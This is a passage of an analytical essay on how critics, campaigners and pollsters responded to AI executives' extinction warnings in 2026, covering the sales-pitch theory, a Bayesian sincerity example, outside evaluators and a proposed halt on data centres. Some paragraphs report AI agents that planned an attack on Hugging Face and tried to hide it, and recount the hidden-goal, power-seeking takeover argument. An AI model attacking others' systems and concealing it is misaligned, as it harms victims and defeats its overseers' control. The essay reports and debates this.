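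Seymour thinks they are wrong because, in his view, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. The usual argument that AI could cause extinction, which he traces to Nick Bostrom, is that an AI may pick up an unintended goal during training, hide it, and then seek power to achieve it. Seymour replies that researchers notice a regular pattern in a model's output, call it a goal, and then slip into treating the goal as a cause that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on.

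This is a fair warning about language, but it does little to settle how dangerous the systems are. A faulty thermostat can burn down a house without having any desires. The Hugging Face agents planned an attack and tried to hide it, and the company they hacked was no safer if their goals were only patterns in their output. Seymour would need to show that such patterns can't extend to gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, which doesn't follow from the system having no inner life.

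Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, made the more modest claim that a warning can be sincere, and even correct, and still help to sell the product. He was answering Coxon, who had written, "This is not a marketing stunt" (Serazio, 2026, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*). OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering share sales that could value them at around a trillion dollars. Customers and investors may reason that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails".

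The sales theory is hard to test because its supporters can fit it to opposite facts. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei was clearly not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. In November, Gebru said that companies were using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. Lennard conceded that AI stocks had fallen during the week of warnings. Good advertising would usually have the opposite effect, but share prices over a few days are weak evidence about investment over several years.

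Coxon's shares are better evidence about his own motives. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value. How much this should affect a reader's view of the danger depends on how likely he would have been to speak out if there were no danger:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

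Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. She expects a chief executive who is about to sell shares to warn of it 90% of the time if it is real and 60% of the time if it isn't, so that warning raises her estimate only to about 14%. She thinks a researcher would give up his shares to warn people 10% of the time if the danger is real and 2% of the time if it isn't. His warning alone would raise her estimate from 10% to about 36%.

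These numbers are invented, and Seymour would dispute the 2%. If people in AI safety learn from one another to expect doom, some of them will make sacrifices for that belief whether or not it is true. Giving up money proves that Coxon was sincere, but people can sincerely hold the same mistaken belief.

### Distrust the companies, believe the danger

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, has campaigned for years against the use of AI in surveillance and war. Its director, Evan Greer, took the warnings seriously rather than calling them a distraction. In a statement the group published on 14 September, *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), she wrote that people couldn't trust "anything these self-interested billionaires say" but should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. She asked for strict regulation to hold companies accountable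 for the harm they had already done and to prevent future harm.

This is coalition framing from an organisation that works on present harms, and Greer used it without having to concede anything to the executives. In the same sentence, she mentioned people using AI to kill each other and swarms of agents doing immense harm. She wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and asked them not to undermine open source models, which anyone can download and modify. That last request could cause trouble in an alliance with safety groups, because nobody can recall a downloaded model if it turns out to be dangerous.

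Futrelle's article appeared on the same day as Greer's statement and Lennard's article. He criticized people who deny the risk. He compared the summer's incidents to cockroaches in a flat, where anyone who sees one can expect to find more. He also quoted Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, who felt the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That percentage is an impression, not a measurement. Futrelle advised being afraid and regulating aggressively.

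The Nation and The Intercept are both left-wing publications, so the disagreement between Futrelle and Lennard wasn't partisan. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, alone published several positions. On 8 September, before the responses to Coxon began, Garrison Lovely argued in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) that AI posed existential risks ranging from extreme disruption of the labour market to security dangers, and that managing them meant confronting the industry's concentrated power. On 16 September Seymour rejected the danger, and on 24 September Marcetic called it worth worrying about. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* took a position close to Lovely's, arguing that AI risked many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not extinction was among them, and asking why private companies should have such power over the future.

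### Danger, messenger and remedy

The responses differ on three separate questions: whether the danger is real, whether anyone should trust the companies to lead the response to it, and what to demand.

Karpf's article is almost entirely about trust. He believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, and he agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he thinks each part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any of it when it became inconvenient. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that the threat of heavy fines makes their work effective.

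He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He argued that if they earned a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earned, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that if they earned as much, the money would come from people with a stake in the company. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed. His objection is strongest against the voluntary first step. Amodei had asked governments to require other companies to match that step, and in November he published principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A law could address Karpf's point about enforcement, but legislators would still have to decide who pays the evaluators.

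| | Is loss of control a real danger? | Should companies lead the response? | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes | Yes, with outside evaluators and government support | Slower, coordinated development |
| Gebru | The claims are overblown | No | Liability under existing laws |
| Fight for the Future | Take it seriously | No | Strict rules on past and future harm |
| Karpf | A race makes serious harm more likely | No | Government enforcement |
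| Rose | Companies have shown they can't control their systems | No | A halt to building data centres |

The critics in the table agree about the companies even though they disagree about the danger. Gebru and Greer could both support a law that makes a company pay when its agents break into someone else's computers, although only Greer fears what later agents might do. Agreement about the danger is a much poorer guide to whether two people would support the same law. The Pentagon official and Gebru both rejected the extinction warning but would be unlikely to support the same AI law.

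Campaigners who want to warn about loss of control don't need the executives. In the Engagious focus groups, warnings from chief executives had failed to persuade conservatives, while a plain account of the OpenAI incident had worked much better. A safety group could describe what the agents did to Hugging Face without mentioning Amodei. That would also answer part of Gebru's complaint, because one company was responsible for the incident and another suffered the damage.

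By November, people who took the danger seriously were also arguing about who should speak for them. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead the opposition instead. On the same website, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that utilitarians inside AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of happy machines.

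Gebru and her co-authors said something similar in 2023, when they attacked longtermism and its visions of "posthumans". Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement that year, now shares part of their suspicion. They thought this philosophy distracted people from real harms, but he thinks it could help cause the extinction he fears. An ethics group might find an alliance with humanists easier to join than one led by effective altruists, but it would still have to decide whether to repeat the warning about extinction.

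### Turning the pause into a halt on data centres

Chris Rose, who writes about campaign strategy, made the boldest attempt to use the warnings for another cause. In *A Strategic Opportunity On AI*, published on 15 September, Rose (2026) urged politicians to respond to the executives' call for a "pause" by stopping the construction of data centres. He advised them not to adopt Amodei's list of fixes, because that would let the industry decide the purpose and length of any pause.

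Governments had accepted the noise, pollution and demand for water that came with the companies' building projects because the industry said it would need ever more computing power to win a strategic race. Rose argues that this justification has gone if the industry's leaders now say that more capable models are too dangerous to develop. A halt to building would also be easy to check, because anybody can see a building site, whereas companies train models in private and describe the work in terms few outsiders understand. Officials can also refuse a permit without waiting for the companies to agree.

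His premise goes further than Amodei's position. Amodei wanted progress to continue at a pace that would "still seem fast". Companies also need data centres to serve existing customers. A halt to construction would leave every finished data centre running, so a company could still move computing power from its customers to training new models. Agents like those that attacked Hugging Face do not need new data centres either. If only one country stopped construction, some of the projects would probably move abroad.

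Even so, the proposal gives residents and safety campaigners a reason to want the same decision. Residents would be spared the noise and the demand for water, and campaigners would get slower growth in the computing power available for training. The proposal also has the public press for something local officials can grant, which earlier calls for a pause and Team Human's pledge did not.

The two groups might disagree about when to let construction resume. A quieter cooling system and a guaranteed water supply could satisfy the residents, while the safety campaigners would want proof that companies could control their models. Rose says society should use the halt to negotiate the rules in public, which only postpones the disagreement. An ethics campaigner concerned with biased hiring software would gain nothing from the halt itself, so she would need to get her demand into those negotiations.

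### Concern and salience in the autumn

Polls taken after the warnings found widespread concern about AI, but voters still cared more about the economy and the cost of living. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, most American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

Wiblin (2026) described the same gap in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in late November. He wrote that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already thought AI was advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue wasn't yet extremely important to them. He thought stopping the race would require AI risk to become the country's top priority, or perhaps its second or third. AI was not among the top three on Saad's list of American voters' priorities.

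Wiblin also sees "a huge cascading shift in attitudes" and links it to more people speaking up. That may be part of the explanation, but the resignations came at the same time as reports of rogue agents, fights over data centres and an election campaign. A single poll in October can't separate their effects, and high concern in October could be left over from the summer. Politicians' actions are just as easy to misread. Alex Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence in the British Parliament on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have prompted it.

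Wiblin suggests that worried people talk to friends, post their opinions and contact their representatives. Most of that would work equally well for someone worried about data centres or schools. He also expects future incidents to cause sudden increases in both concern and salience. Researchers could prepare for the next one by asking a panel of voters every week how they rank AI against other issues and which AI harms they have in mind. A rise in AI's ranking would show that the issue had become more important to voters, and the harms they named would show whether extinction had gained attention at the expense of other AI harms.
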